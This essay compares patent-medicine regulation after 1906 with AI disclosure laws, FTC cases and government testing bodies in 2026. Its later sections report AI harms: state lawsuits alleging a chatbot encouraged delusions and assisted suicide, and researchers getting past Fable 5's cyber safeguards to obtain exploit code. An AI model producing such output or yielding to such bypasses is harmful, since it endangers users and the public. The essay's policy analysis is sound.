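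Neither company denied this in the replies that Mills printed. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage. The replies make the report more believable, but they don't confirm its details.

A reader can check much less of Mills's story than of Adams's. Adams named the hospitals and physicians he had written to, so anyone could have written to them again. Mills's sources were anonymous, and some may have worked elsewhere, since she attributed part of the account to people inside and outside the companies. She did not say how many employees she meant by "many". The claim that models were hard to control is a judgement that depends on which tests the sources had in mind. Mills gave good evidence of serious disagreement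 inside the companies, but somebody would need access to the models and the test results to find out whether the worried employees were right.

### Employees who speak out

AI developers can use contracts to discourage leaks, much as medicine makers used them to silence newspapers in 1905. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. The promise would have silenced people whom newspapers needed to interview, and employees who refused to make it risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI abandoned the practice after her story.

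A California law passed in September 2025 protects some of these employees. It covers those who work on managing serious safety risks, and forbids frontier developers from punishing them for reporting a catastrophic danger, or a violation of the law, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. As enacted, it does not protect an employee who gives the same information to a reporter.

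This limit is defensible because an official can demand test results and keep them confidential, whereas a reporter might publish details that help criminals or rival companies. But the limit also leaves the public dependent on officials to act. Adams complained that New York City's health department had found dangerous amounts of cocaine in several catarrh powders and kept the results to itself for more than two years. An employee in California whose warning officials likewise kept to themselves would have to risk her job to tell anybody else.

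### Publishers' deals with AI developers

Some news publishers now receive money from AI developers, mostly for the use of their articles. The Associated Press licensed part of its archive to OpenAI in 2023. News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*, made a deal with OpenAI in May 2024 that the *Journal* valued at more than $250 million over five years. In January 2025 Axios announced that OpenAI would help pay for its expansion into four more cities.

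These three publishers published the stories about GPT-6.1 Astra and the fears of AI companies' staff. The *Journal* revealed a decision that OpenAI had not announced, and Axios reported that many OpenAI employees thought its newest models too dangerous to release. This is some evidence against the simplest worry, that a paid publisher will suppress bad news as the Massachusetts papers did. OpenAI's payments of about $50 million a year are also well under one per cent of News Corp's revenue, so OpenAI could not threaten News Corp the way the medicine makers threatened the Cleveland *Press*. Axios is smaller, and money that pays directly for journalism is harder to replace.

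Two stories cannot rule out subtler effects, such as an editor giving a reporter less time to investigate a partner. One could compare how often publishers ran critical investigations of a developer before and after signing a deal with it, and compare any change with the record of publishers that never signed. This would be imperfect because some publishers without deals have their own grievances against developers. The *New York Times*, for example, sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023.

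Sullivan had stronger evidence than any such comparison, because he had the contracts and could print their clauses. Publishers have mostly kept the full terms of their AI deals private, so readers cannot check whether a developer may cancel a deal over hostile coverage.

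## Labels, disclosure duties and false-claim law

The exposés helped pass the Food and Drugs Act, which took effect in January 1907 and made medicine sellers tell buyers some of what was in the bottle. Most earlier attempts had failed. Reier's *The Struggle for Federal Food and Drugs Legislation* reports that Congress received 190 measures to protect buyers of food and drugs between January 1879 and June 1906. Eight became law, and 141 disappeared after they were introduced. Recent AI laws in California and New York take a similar approach, requiring the seller to publish information and allowing officials to punish false statements afterwards.

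### What sellers had to print

The Act made it illegal to ship a "misbranded" medicine from one state to another. A medicine was misbranded if any statement on its label about the product or its ingredients was "false or misleading in any particular", or if the maker sold it under another product's name. Makers also had to state the amount of any alcohol, morphine, opium, cocaine, heroin, eucaine, chloroform, cannabis, chloral hydrate or acetanilid in the package. U.S. Congress (1912) kept this list when it amended the Act.

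The list included ingredients in many of the products Adams had attacked, such as the alcohol in Peruna and the acetanilid in Orangeine. But the makers of Liquozone had nothing to declare, because its ingredients, sulphuric acid and water, were not on the list.

About 27 years later, when Congress was considering a replacement for the Act, the lawyer Fisher described the remaining gaps in *The Proposed Food and Drugs Act*. A maker could leave any other poison or habit-forming drug off the label, and a "Peroxide Cream" needed only a trace of peroxide. The Act did not cover cosmetics, "health" lamps or slimming pills, the last because obesity was not strictly a disease. Apparently a shipper could even send an unlabelled product across a state line and then stick a false label on it, unless it contained one of the ten drugs.

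The largest gap was advertising. A seller could bottle orange-coloured sugar water, label it correctly, and then promise cures in newspapers, on billboards and, by the 1930s, on the radio. Fishbein said this gap made the AMA's councils necessary.

The penalties were also small. A first offence of shipping a misbranded medicine carried a fine of up to $200, which a company could earn back by selling a few hundred bottles at a dollar each. A repeat offender risked a $300 fine, a year in prison or both. The government could also seize the goods, which might cost a seller more than the fine. The National Library of Medicine's *Misbranding of (1) Stearns' Astringosol* records a 1930s case in which a wholesaler pleaded guilty over thirteen remedies and paid $400, or about $31 for each.

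### "Guaranteed under the Food and Drugs Act"

A druggist could not know whether every label in his shop was accurate, so Congress gave him a defence. Under section 9, which the FDA's *Federal Food and Drugs Act of 1906* reproduces, he could escape prosecution by producing a guarantee that the product was properly labelled, signed by the maker or wholesaler who had sold it to him. If the guarantee was false, the signer faced the penalties instead. This sensibly placed the risk on those more likely to know the recipe.

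However, makers also printed the words "Guaranteed under the Pure Food and Drugs Act, June 30, 1906" on packages. The guarantee was the maker's own, but customers who had not heard of section 9 could easily think that the government had tested the medicine and vouched for it. The line appeared on Dr. Johnson's Mild Combination Treatment for Cancer, which federal prosecutors called "wholly worthless". From 1914 the government phased out the wording because it misled buyers.

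### *United States v. Johnson*

The cancer treatment led to the court decision that weakened the Act most. Johnson had shipped his products from Missouri to Washington, D.C. He promised "splendid results" against cancer from one of them, a "Blood Purifier", if taken with the rest of the treatment. Prosecutors charged that he knew this was false. A district judge dismissed the charges, and in *United States v. Johnson* (1911) the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the dismissal, six to three.

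Writing for the majority, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes held that the Act banned only false statements about a product's identity, possibly including its strength, quality and purity. The other kinds of misbranding in the Act, such as a false place of origin, all concerned what was in the package, not what it would do for a patient. The Act also punished innocent mistakes. Holmes thought Congress might naturally make sellers bear that risk for the contents of their bottles, but was unlikely to make them answer for "mistaken praise". Finally, Congress had left government chemists to determine whether a product was misbranded, which made sense for ingredients but hardly for medical effects.

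Justice Charles Evans Hughes replied that Congress had considered a narrower law and rejected it. At one stage the Senate's bill covered only statements about "constituent ingredients". The House removed "constituent", and the two chambers' negotiators then added words that covered any statement about the article itself. Sellers had apparently accepted this broader meaning too, since in nearly thirty cases they had pleaded guilty or not defended the goods. One case involved Cancerine, whose maker had promised "a specific cure for cancer in all its forms". Hughes acknowledged that physicians disagreed about a great deal, and would have upheld a conviction only if a remedy was worthless beyond any question of opinion.

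Hughes had the better argument about what Congress meant, because it is hard to see why else the negotiators would have added those words. Holmes still had a good point about the chemists. A chemist could show that a bottle contained no opium, but showing that the contents did not cure cancer would take physicians and perhaps trials on patients.

### The Sherley Amendment and proof of intent

Congress responded in August 1912 with the Sherley Amendment, which banned statements about a medicine's curative effect that were "false and fraudulent". Because of the word "and", prosecutors had to prove both that the medicine did not work as the seller claimed and that the seller had meant to deceive.

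The Supreme Court upheld the amendment in *Seven Cases of Eckman's Alterative v. United States of America* (1916). Each package of the medicine contained a circular that declared, "We know it has cured and that it has and will cure Tuberculosis." The company argued that the amendment did not apply to circulars and was unconstitutional. The Court rejected both arguments in an opinion by Hughes. It said prosecutors had to establish "actual intent to deceive", though they could infer it from the circumstances. It explained that Congress had deliberately excluded questions on which practitioners honestly disagreed.

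The government won, but its task was unusually easy. The company disputed the law and the wording of the charges instead of the facts, so prosecutors never had to prove what its managers believed about tuberculosis.

Congress could also have exempted honest disagreements about whether a remedy worked without requiring proof of intent. Under Hughes's test of 1911, a claim would have counted as false only if no informed person could think the remedy worked. A seller who had never tested his plainly worthless medicine would have failed that standard. Under the Sherley Amendment, his ignorance could help him by supporting his claim of good faith.

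Fisher found that courts admitted testimonials as evidence of a seller's good faith, even without proof that they were true or that the supposed customers had written them. A court ruled in 1929 that a seller could not avoid the law by putting his false claims in a customer's words, but he could still show a jury grateful letters and say that he had believed them. In Troesken's model, testimonials also kept customers buying after a medicine had failed.

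Banbar was a diabetes remedy made from a weed called horsetail, and diabetics who relied on it instead of insulin risked their lives. The government prosecuted its seller, and FDA officials displayed the testimonials of satisfied users beside the same people's death certificates. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Alleged misbranding of Banbar* (1934), a jury found the seller not guilty. The record does not give the jury's reasons. Some jurors may have doubted that Banbar was useless, or they may have accepted that it was and acquitted him anyway because the death certificates did not show that he knew it would fail.

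Judges could be lenient even when intent was not at issue. One company's label praised the healing powers of its spring water, and the company successfully defended it by arguing that any water would do the same if people drank enough. The judge called the label "as close an adherence to the truth as is customary in commercial labels". Sellers also learned to promise a "remedy" instead of a "cure". Courts treated the two words differently, but Fisher thought "remedy" often fooled buyers just as well.

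Law and Libecap conclude that the government never successfully regulated patent medicines under the Act. They blame the burden of proving fraud and the sellers who closed down or moved before officials could catch them. The government's chemists had more success with food companies, which wanted their technical advice and quality certificates, while sellers of worthless medicine had no use for either. When Congress replaced the Act in 1938, it dropped the requirement to prove fraud. According to *Act of 1938*, the drafters of an earlier reform bill had considered that requirement a serious handicap.

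### Whether labels changed the medicines

Requiring labels to name ten drugs probably achieved more than banning false claims of cures, because a chemist could check a label without knowing what the seller believed. Some makers changed their recipes. Antikamnia had been mostly acetanilid, but its makers replaced that drug in their American product with a related painkiller, acetphenetidin, and could then state on the package that it contained no acetanilid. In 1914 the Supreme Court ruled that the label also had to identify the new drug as a derivative of acetanilid.

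The change did not necessarily make Antikamnia safe, because acetphenetidin, better known as phenacetin, damages the kidneys. The FDA eventually took it off the market. Naming particular drugs gave makers a reason to avoid them, but also to look for unlisted substitutes.

There is less evidence about how buyers responded. In *The American Disease*, the historian David Musto cites an estimate that sales of patent medicines containing opiates fell by about a third after labelling began. If that is right, many customers stopped buying once they knew what they were taking, or makers took the opiates out. But the exposés had frightened people at about the same time, and several states were restricting narcotics, so labelling cannot explain the whole decline. Makers also changed recipes for other reasons. Peruna's makers, for example, added laxatives mainly because federal tax officials had threatened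 to treat it as liquor. Comparing sales of medicines that contained a listed drug with those of similar medicines that did not, before and after 1907, would help isolate the effect of labels.

Labels did not stop the trade as a whole from growing, and some sellers moved their promises off the label. Fisher's example is Lydia Pinkham's compound, whose makers shifted their medical claims to advertisements that the Act did not cover.

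### What AI developers must publish

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that make developers disclose information about their models. None of these laws requires a developer to get government approval before releasing a frontier model.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What the public sees | Who can check it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | The attorney general, by investigating and suing | $1 million per violation |
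| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, in force from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | A new state office and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | A summary of the training data | The European Commission, which can demand documents and access to models | 3 per cent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

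SB 53 applies its strictest rules to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Such a company must explain in its safety framework how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger the public if it explains why. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days.

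A developer breaks the law if it makes a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its frontier models. The ban applies wherever the developer makes the statement. The makers of Lydia Pinkham's compound moved their claims from the label to advertisements, but a developer could not escape this ban by moving a claim from a system card to an interview. However, the ban covers only catastrophic risk and the company's handling of it, so it does not apply to a false claim that a chatbot is safe for a lonely teenager.

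The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. This is much better than the Sherley standard, because sincerity alone is not enough to qualify for the exemption. A developer that declared a model safe without testing it might believe the claim, but would struggle to show that the belief was reasonable.

A large developer can also be fined for failing to follow its own framework, which makes vague promises safer than precise ones. A promise to "take appropriate measures" is much harder to break than a promise to stop training if a model passes a specific test. Medicine sellers had a similar reason to write "remedy" instead of "cure".

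No one has to check these documents before a developer publishes them. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. According to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, some critics objected that even this bill relied too much on developers to assess and report their own risks, which could lead to superficial compliance. The objection applies more strongly to SB 53, which has no audit requirement. A developer could also boast that it complies with SB 53, and customers might mistake this for California's approval of its models, much as medicine buyers misunderstood the guarantee on labels.

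SB 53 may also cover fewer models than its drafters expected, because it defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* describes the same threshold in SB 1047, along with the worry that more efficient training would let dangerous models fall below it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Unless California counts the operations differently, SB 53 does not require Anthropic to publish a report on those models. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but a less willing developer could stop. Antikamnia's makers changed their recipe to avoid a listed drug, but AI developers may leave the law's scope without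 trying to, because they already have a commercial reason to train efficiently.

New York's law follows California's closely. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will assess large developers and publish yearly reports. The office could check developers more regularly than California does, depending on its staff and how much developers have to show it.

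The European rules require less public disclosure but give officials more power to check developers' claims. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, give other information to companies that build on their models, and keep detailed technical documents that the Commission's AI Office can request. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

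The EU could fine a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue up to $600 million. California could fine it at most $1 million per violation, which is less than half an hour's revenue. Like the $200 fine of 1906, the California fine would probably matter less than the publicity, although a developer with many violations could owe more.

### Cases against false AI claims

Older consumer-protection laws cover many of the claims that the new AI laws leave out. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. It doesn't have to prove that the seller meant to deceive. It also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so a seller cannot defend a claim by saying it never tested the product.

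Most of the FTC's cases on exaggerated AI capability have been against small companies whose claims were easy to test. DoNotPay sold what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer, and in September 2024 DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. Workado advertised that its tool was 98 per cent accurate at telling whether a person or an AI had written a text. According to the FTC, independent testing found that it was 53 per cent accurate on general writing, hardly better than chance. Workado agreed to stop making such claims without evidence, but paid no fine.

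Neither case would have been easy to prove under the Sherley standard. Workado might have believed its figure, perhaps because the tool did better on the academic writing that the FTC alleged it was trained for. That belief did not matter under the FTC's standard, because Workado had also advertised the tool for other kinds of writing.

Safety claims about frontier models are harder to test from outside, and the FTC has recently begun to demand internal information from their developers. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it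 designs its models.

A subpoena gives the FTC a power that METR lacks, because a company that dislikes the questions can't withdraw from the investigation. The FTC can issue one without accusing the company of anything, and it may find nothing wrong. The public may learn less from the investigation than from a METR review, because the FTC usually keeps the documents it obtains confidential unless it brings a case.

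Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida's suit in June. According to Tech Policy Press, the states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry. Both sides could be partly right, since a company can have the best protections in its industry and still overstate how well they work.

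Most states let an attorney general win a deception case without proving intent, though some reserve the largest penalties for deliberate violations. The table compares what officials must prove about a statement under each kind of law.

| Law | What officials must prove about the statement | Whether the seller's state of mind matters |
|---|---|---|
| 1906 Act after *Johnson* | It was false or misleading about the product's identity or ingredients | No |
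| Sherley Amendment | It was false about the medicine's curative effect | Yes, they must prove intent to deceive |
| SB 53 | It was materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk or the company's handling of it | Partly, since honest and reasonable statements are exempt |
| FTC Act and most state consumer laws | It was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them | Usually not, except for some penalties |

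Under the Sherley standard, the states would have to prove that OpenAI's managers knew ChatGPT was unsafe for children when they called it safe. OpenAI could offer letters from satisfied parents as evidence of good faith, as medicine sellers did. Such letters would matter much less under most consumer laws, because a company can break those laws by misleading people even if it believes its own claims.

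The problem that troubled Holmes remains even when intent need not be proved. A court can decide fairly easily whether a company ran the test it described or switched on the safeguard it advertised, but a claim such as "the risk of catastrophe is low" is much harder to judge. METR agreed with that conclusion about Anthropic's July models but found the company's report far from adequate, and another competent evaluator might have disagreed with both. An attorney general challenging such a claim would probably do better to look for a false fact in the evidence behind it, such as an incident the company left out.

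## Government laboratories and the power to block a product

An attorney general looking for a false fact in a seller's evidence needs test results. Around 1900, government chemists often had them, but buyers did not always hear about them. Adams complained that New York City's Health Department kept its analyses of cocaine in catarrh powders to itself for more than two years. The Massachusetts State Board of Health printed its results with the brand names. It found 41.6 per cent alcohol in Parker's Tonic, which its makers recommended to drunkards. Kaufman's Sulphur Bitters, sold as free of alcohol, contained 20.5 per cent alcohol and no sulphur. Edward Bok, editor of the *Ladies' Home Journal*, reprinted the Massachusetts figures in 1904 for readers across the country.

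Neither office could take a medicine off the market just because it was dangerous or useless. Congress gave federal officials that power in stages, mostly after disasters.

### Harvey Wiley's Bureau of Chemistry

Harvey Wiley ran the Department of Agriculture's Bureau of Chemistry from 1883 to 1912. In late 1902 he began feeding food preservatives to a dozen young men, whom reporters called the Poison Squad. The men ate only what Wiley's kitchen served. They started on ordinary food while chemists weighed their meals and analysed their excreta, then took a preservative such as borax, and finally returned to ordinary food. Wiley first hid the borax in the butter, but the men guessed and stopped eating butter, so he switched to capsules.

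Wiley could compare each man with himself, which was better evidence than most people had about preservatives. But he had no second group eating the same meals without the preservative, and the men knew what they were swallowing. The effects of a cold or of worry could have been mistaken for poisoning. In 1908 President Roosevelt appointed a board of scientists under the chemist Ira Remsen to check some of Wiley's conclusions. Its members fed sodium benzoate to their own volunteers and found small doses harmless. American regulators still allow benzoate in food, though not borax or formaldehyde, which Wiley also condemned.

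The experiments made Wiley famous, and he used his fame to build an alliance for a federal law. He lectured to women's clubs and worked with state food chemists and the AMA. He also had business allies, including Heinz, which sold ketchup without preservatives, and the distillers of straight whiskey.

Wiley's critics objected most to his support for the distillers of straight whiskey, which was aged in barrels. Rival producers mixed whiskey with neutral spirit, colouring and flavouring and sold the blend for less. Wiley held that only straight whiskey was genuine and wanted much of the rest labelled as imitation. In *The Politics of Purity* (1999), Clayton Coppin and Jack High argue that he built up his bureau by helping some producers against others. The chemistry gives them some support, because neutral spirit usually contained less fusel oil, the by-product people blamed for whiskey's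 ill effects. Concern for health would therefore not have led Wiley to prefer straight whiskey. He could still defend his rule as a way to keep names honest, since some blenders sold new spirit as old bourbon. In 1909 President Taft let both kinds use the name whiskey if producers stated the kind on the label.

Wiley needed allies because his bureau had little power, even after the 1906 Act. His chemists could only recommend a prosecution, and his superiors could overrule him. In 1907 the Secretary of Agriculture set up a three-member board on which the other two officials could outvote Wiley, and the next year the Remsen board took over the dispute about preservatives. He resigned in 1912 and went to work for *Good Housekeeping*. His successor, Carl Alsberg, was more interested in advising food companies than in fighting them. Reformers had trusted Wiley personally, and the bureau lost much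 of that trust to the magazine when he left.

### The elixir and the sleeping pill

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug that worked well against infections. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity, which no law required it to test.

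Physicians in Tulsa wrote to the AMA after several patients died, and the AMA's laboratory identified the solvent. Federal inspectors then traced the shipments and recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. Those six gallons killed 107 people. The FDA had legal grounds to seize the rest only because Massengill had called the product an "elixir" rather than a "solution." An elixir was supposed to contain alcohol and this one had none, so the bottles were misbranded.

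A ban on false claims could not have saved these patients, because Massengill had made no false claim about the solvent. It had sold the drug without checking whether the solvent was safe. The 1938 Act therefore required companies to test a new drug for safety, send the results to the FDA, and wait 60 days before selling it. The FDA could extend the wait to 180 days. It could also refuse the drug, but only after giving the maker notice and the chance of a hearing.

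Merrell, an American drug company, applied to sell thalidomide under this law in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who handled the application, found the evidence of safety incomplete and, before the 60 days ran out, told the company what was missing. Merrell sent more evidence, which restarted the 60-day period, and Kelsey again found it inadequate. She was particularly worried about nerve damage, which a British physician had reported in a letter to a medical journal. The exchange was still going on in November 1961, when the German maker withdrew the drug because of birth defects.

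Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market, but while the application was pending, Merrell gave about 2.5 million tablets to more than a thousand American doctors, supposedly for research. The 1938 Act barely regulated such trials, and many of the doctors kept no proper record of who took the tablets. The FDA later counted 17 American children with birth defects linked to thalidomide, although some of their mothers had obtained it abroad.

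The 1962 amendments brought drug trials under federal control and ended automatic approval. They also required makers to show that a drug worked, through "adequate and well-controlled investigations". The effectiveness requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which worked as a sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on drug prices and useless drugs since 1959, and the thalidomide scandal rescued his bill.

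In 1966 the FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the drugs it had cleared on safety alone since 1938. A 1984 tally covers 3,443 products.

| Result of the review by 1984 | Products | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 2,225 | 65% |
| Not effective | 1,051 | 31% |
| Undecided | 167 | 5% |

Some of the drugs that failed may have worked, since a drug failed if nobody had produced a good trial of it. Still, the review largely covered medicines that physicians had been prescribing for years, and nearly a third could not meet a standard that the profession had never managed to impose on its suppliers. The review also shows how slowly a regulator corrects its past approvals, since it was not quite finished 22 years after the law passed.

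### Required tests tied to a veto

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, has tried to specify what people want when they ask for "an FDA for AI". *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation by two linked powers. The regulator requires a company to run tests, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Many agencies have only one of these powers. An official may be able to demand test reports but not stop a sale, or may refuse a licence without requiring any experiment.

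An example with invented numbers shows why testing should be linked to the power to block a product. Suppose a company expects to earn $300 million from a product and would lose $1 billion if it caused a disaster. On average, the company gains from releasing the product if the chance of disaster is below 30 per cent. If the product is worth $300 million to the public but a disaster would cost the public $10 billion, the public gains only if the chance is below 3 per cent. A regulator with a veto can insist on 3 per cent, so the company has to keep testing until the evidence shows that the product meets that standard. If the regulator had no veto, the company could stop testing at 30 per cent. A regulator with a veto but no tests would have to guess whether the product met either standard.

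Carpenter and Ezell add that drug companies have a lasting reason to behave well. They make more money from new drugs than old ones, so a company that deceives the regulator today risks slower decisions on its later drugs. AI developers should feel this pressure even more strongly because they replace their models every few months.

The same authors doubt that the system would transfer easily to frontier AI, partly because they expect the product to be hard to define. A drug is a particular molecule and stays the same after approval. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, were one underlying model with different safeguards, and a regulator could have treated them as one product or two. The regulator would also have to decide whether new memory software, which raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by more than half, requires a new application.

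Their other doubts concern risks that spread from one user or system to another, development shared among many companies, and harms that nobody can list in advance. The last seems the most serious. Drug reviewers know that many medicines damage the liver, and they have standard ways to measure the damage and estimate how often it will happen. As Cotra pointed out, AI evaluators have no settled way to measure whether a model would undermine human control. If the law required a test that nobody knows how to design, officials would have to approve every model or block them all.

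In an earlier draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter (2024) also worried that production might spread to so many places that regulators could not see it. He thought approval would be more feasible with fewer producers. The situation in 2026 looks better than he feared, because only a handful of well-known companies train the strongest models. Open-weight models remain a problem, since a regulator cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

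Carpenter still suggested that governments try parts of the system, partly because AI rules might be easier to reverse than rules in other fields.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was more confident. In *Safe before sale* (2023), Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop proposed that regulators check the most capable models at several points during development and after release. Developers would have to prove their models were safe enough, and compulsory fees would pay for the regulator. In its 2024 report on the lessons of the FDA, the AI Now Institute, an American group critical of the large technology companies, stressed a different benefit, which is that to sell a drug, companies must produce information about it that would not otherwise exist.

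AI Now's point is the best answer to the doubt about measurement. Tests of AI risk are poor partly because developers lose no sales when the tests are poor. But Carpenter and Ezell note that drug regulators also borrowed much of their method from others, such as cancer researchers who had worked out how to run trials in phases. A veto would give developers a reason to pay for better tests, but someone would still have to invent them.

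### Two institutes that test without a veto

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, has a small office for testing AI models. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists cyberattacks, biological dangers and chemical weapons as the office's main subjects. The office also looks for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign models. Developers take part voluntarily. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let the office test models before release.

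The public has seen less of this work since June 2026. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reviews while the government carried out a new executive order. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. But NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. CAISI may therefore have stopped a little later than the *Journal* suggested, or published a review of a Chinese model after it stopped publishing reviews of American ones.

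The office is also weak in ways that Wiley would have recognised. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, said the government hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the staff to report to it informally. Critics feared the White House would soften the staff's findings to please the industry, while others hoped the arrangement would bring the office more influence and money. The office's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

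The UK's AI Security Institute publishes more. It reported, for example, that recent open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, a smaller gap than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. It also published in *Science* a large study of how AI models persuade people. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release.

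But the institute cannot make a developer hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that it depends on the companies' goodwill and that its early access has been under threat. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made similar complaints the next day in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Among the gaps it listed in British law were the lack of statutory access to models, independent verification of safety claims, and a power to stop a dangerous system. If the institute finds that a model is dangerous, it can tell the developer, the government and perhaps the public, but, much like the Massachusetts board, it has no power to block the model.

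### The order against Fable 5

In June 2026 the American government used a veto that was not based on any required tests. The executive order of 2 June had seemed to rule this out. It set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could show the government a model up to 30 days before release and the National Security Agency would run classified tests, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* noted that the order expressly disclaimed any authority to license models or clear them in advance.

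Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for defensive work. On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. The letter left Americans free to use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both off for everyone.

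Both sides agree that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, but they disagree about how much this mattered. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the discovery to Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable to point out several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same exploit code. On these results, blocking Fable would have kept very little from a foreign attacker.

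Officials replied that the bypass had unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Fortune (2026). Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that the administration blamed the company's conduct. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cited a Semafor report that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the bypass, though Semafor could not say how the government knew.

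In July members of Congress questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. S&P Global (2026) reported that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. He said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said assessment was CAISI's job. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

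CAISI's view is therefore important, and the best public account of it comes from Anthropic, which wrote that CAISI had tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is right, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place when the letter arrived. The letter could still have been justified, because strong safeguards can have a dangerous gap and CAISI may have done its tests afterwards. CAISI could have cleared this up by publishing a short report.

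Anthropic has the stronger argument about what Amazon demonstrated, because it named the models that could do the same. But the bypass may unlock more than Amazon demonstrated. Anthropic's tests compared other models with the examples in Amazon's report, and an attacker might have used the bypass on harder targets. To settle this, an independent team would have to try the bypass on a wide range of tasks and compare the results with what weaker models could do.

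The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day after 19 days offline. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks and deal with them, to contribute to standards for later models, and to tell the government about malicious activity. It had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked more of customers' harmless programming requests. *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (Axios, 2026) quotes Lutnick as saying that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, although under the executive order of 2 June it should not have needed approval.

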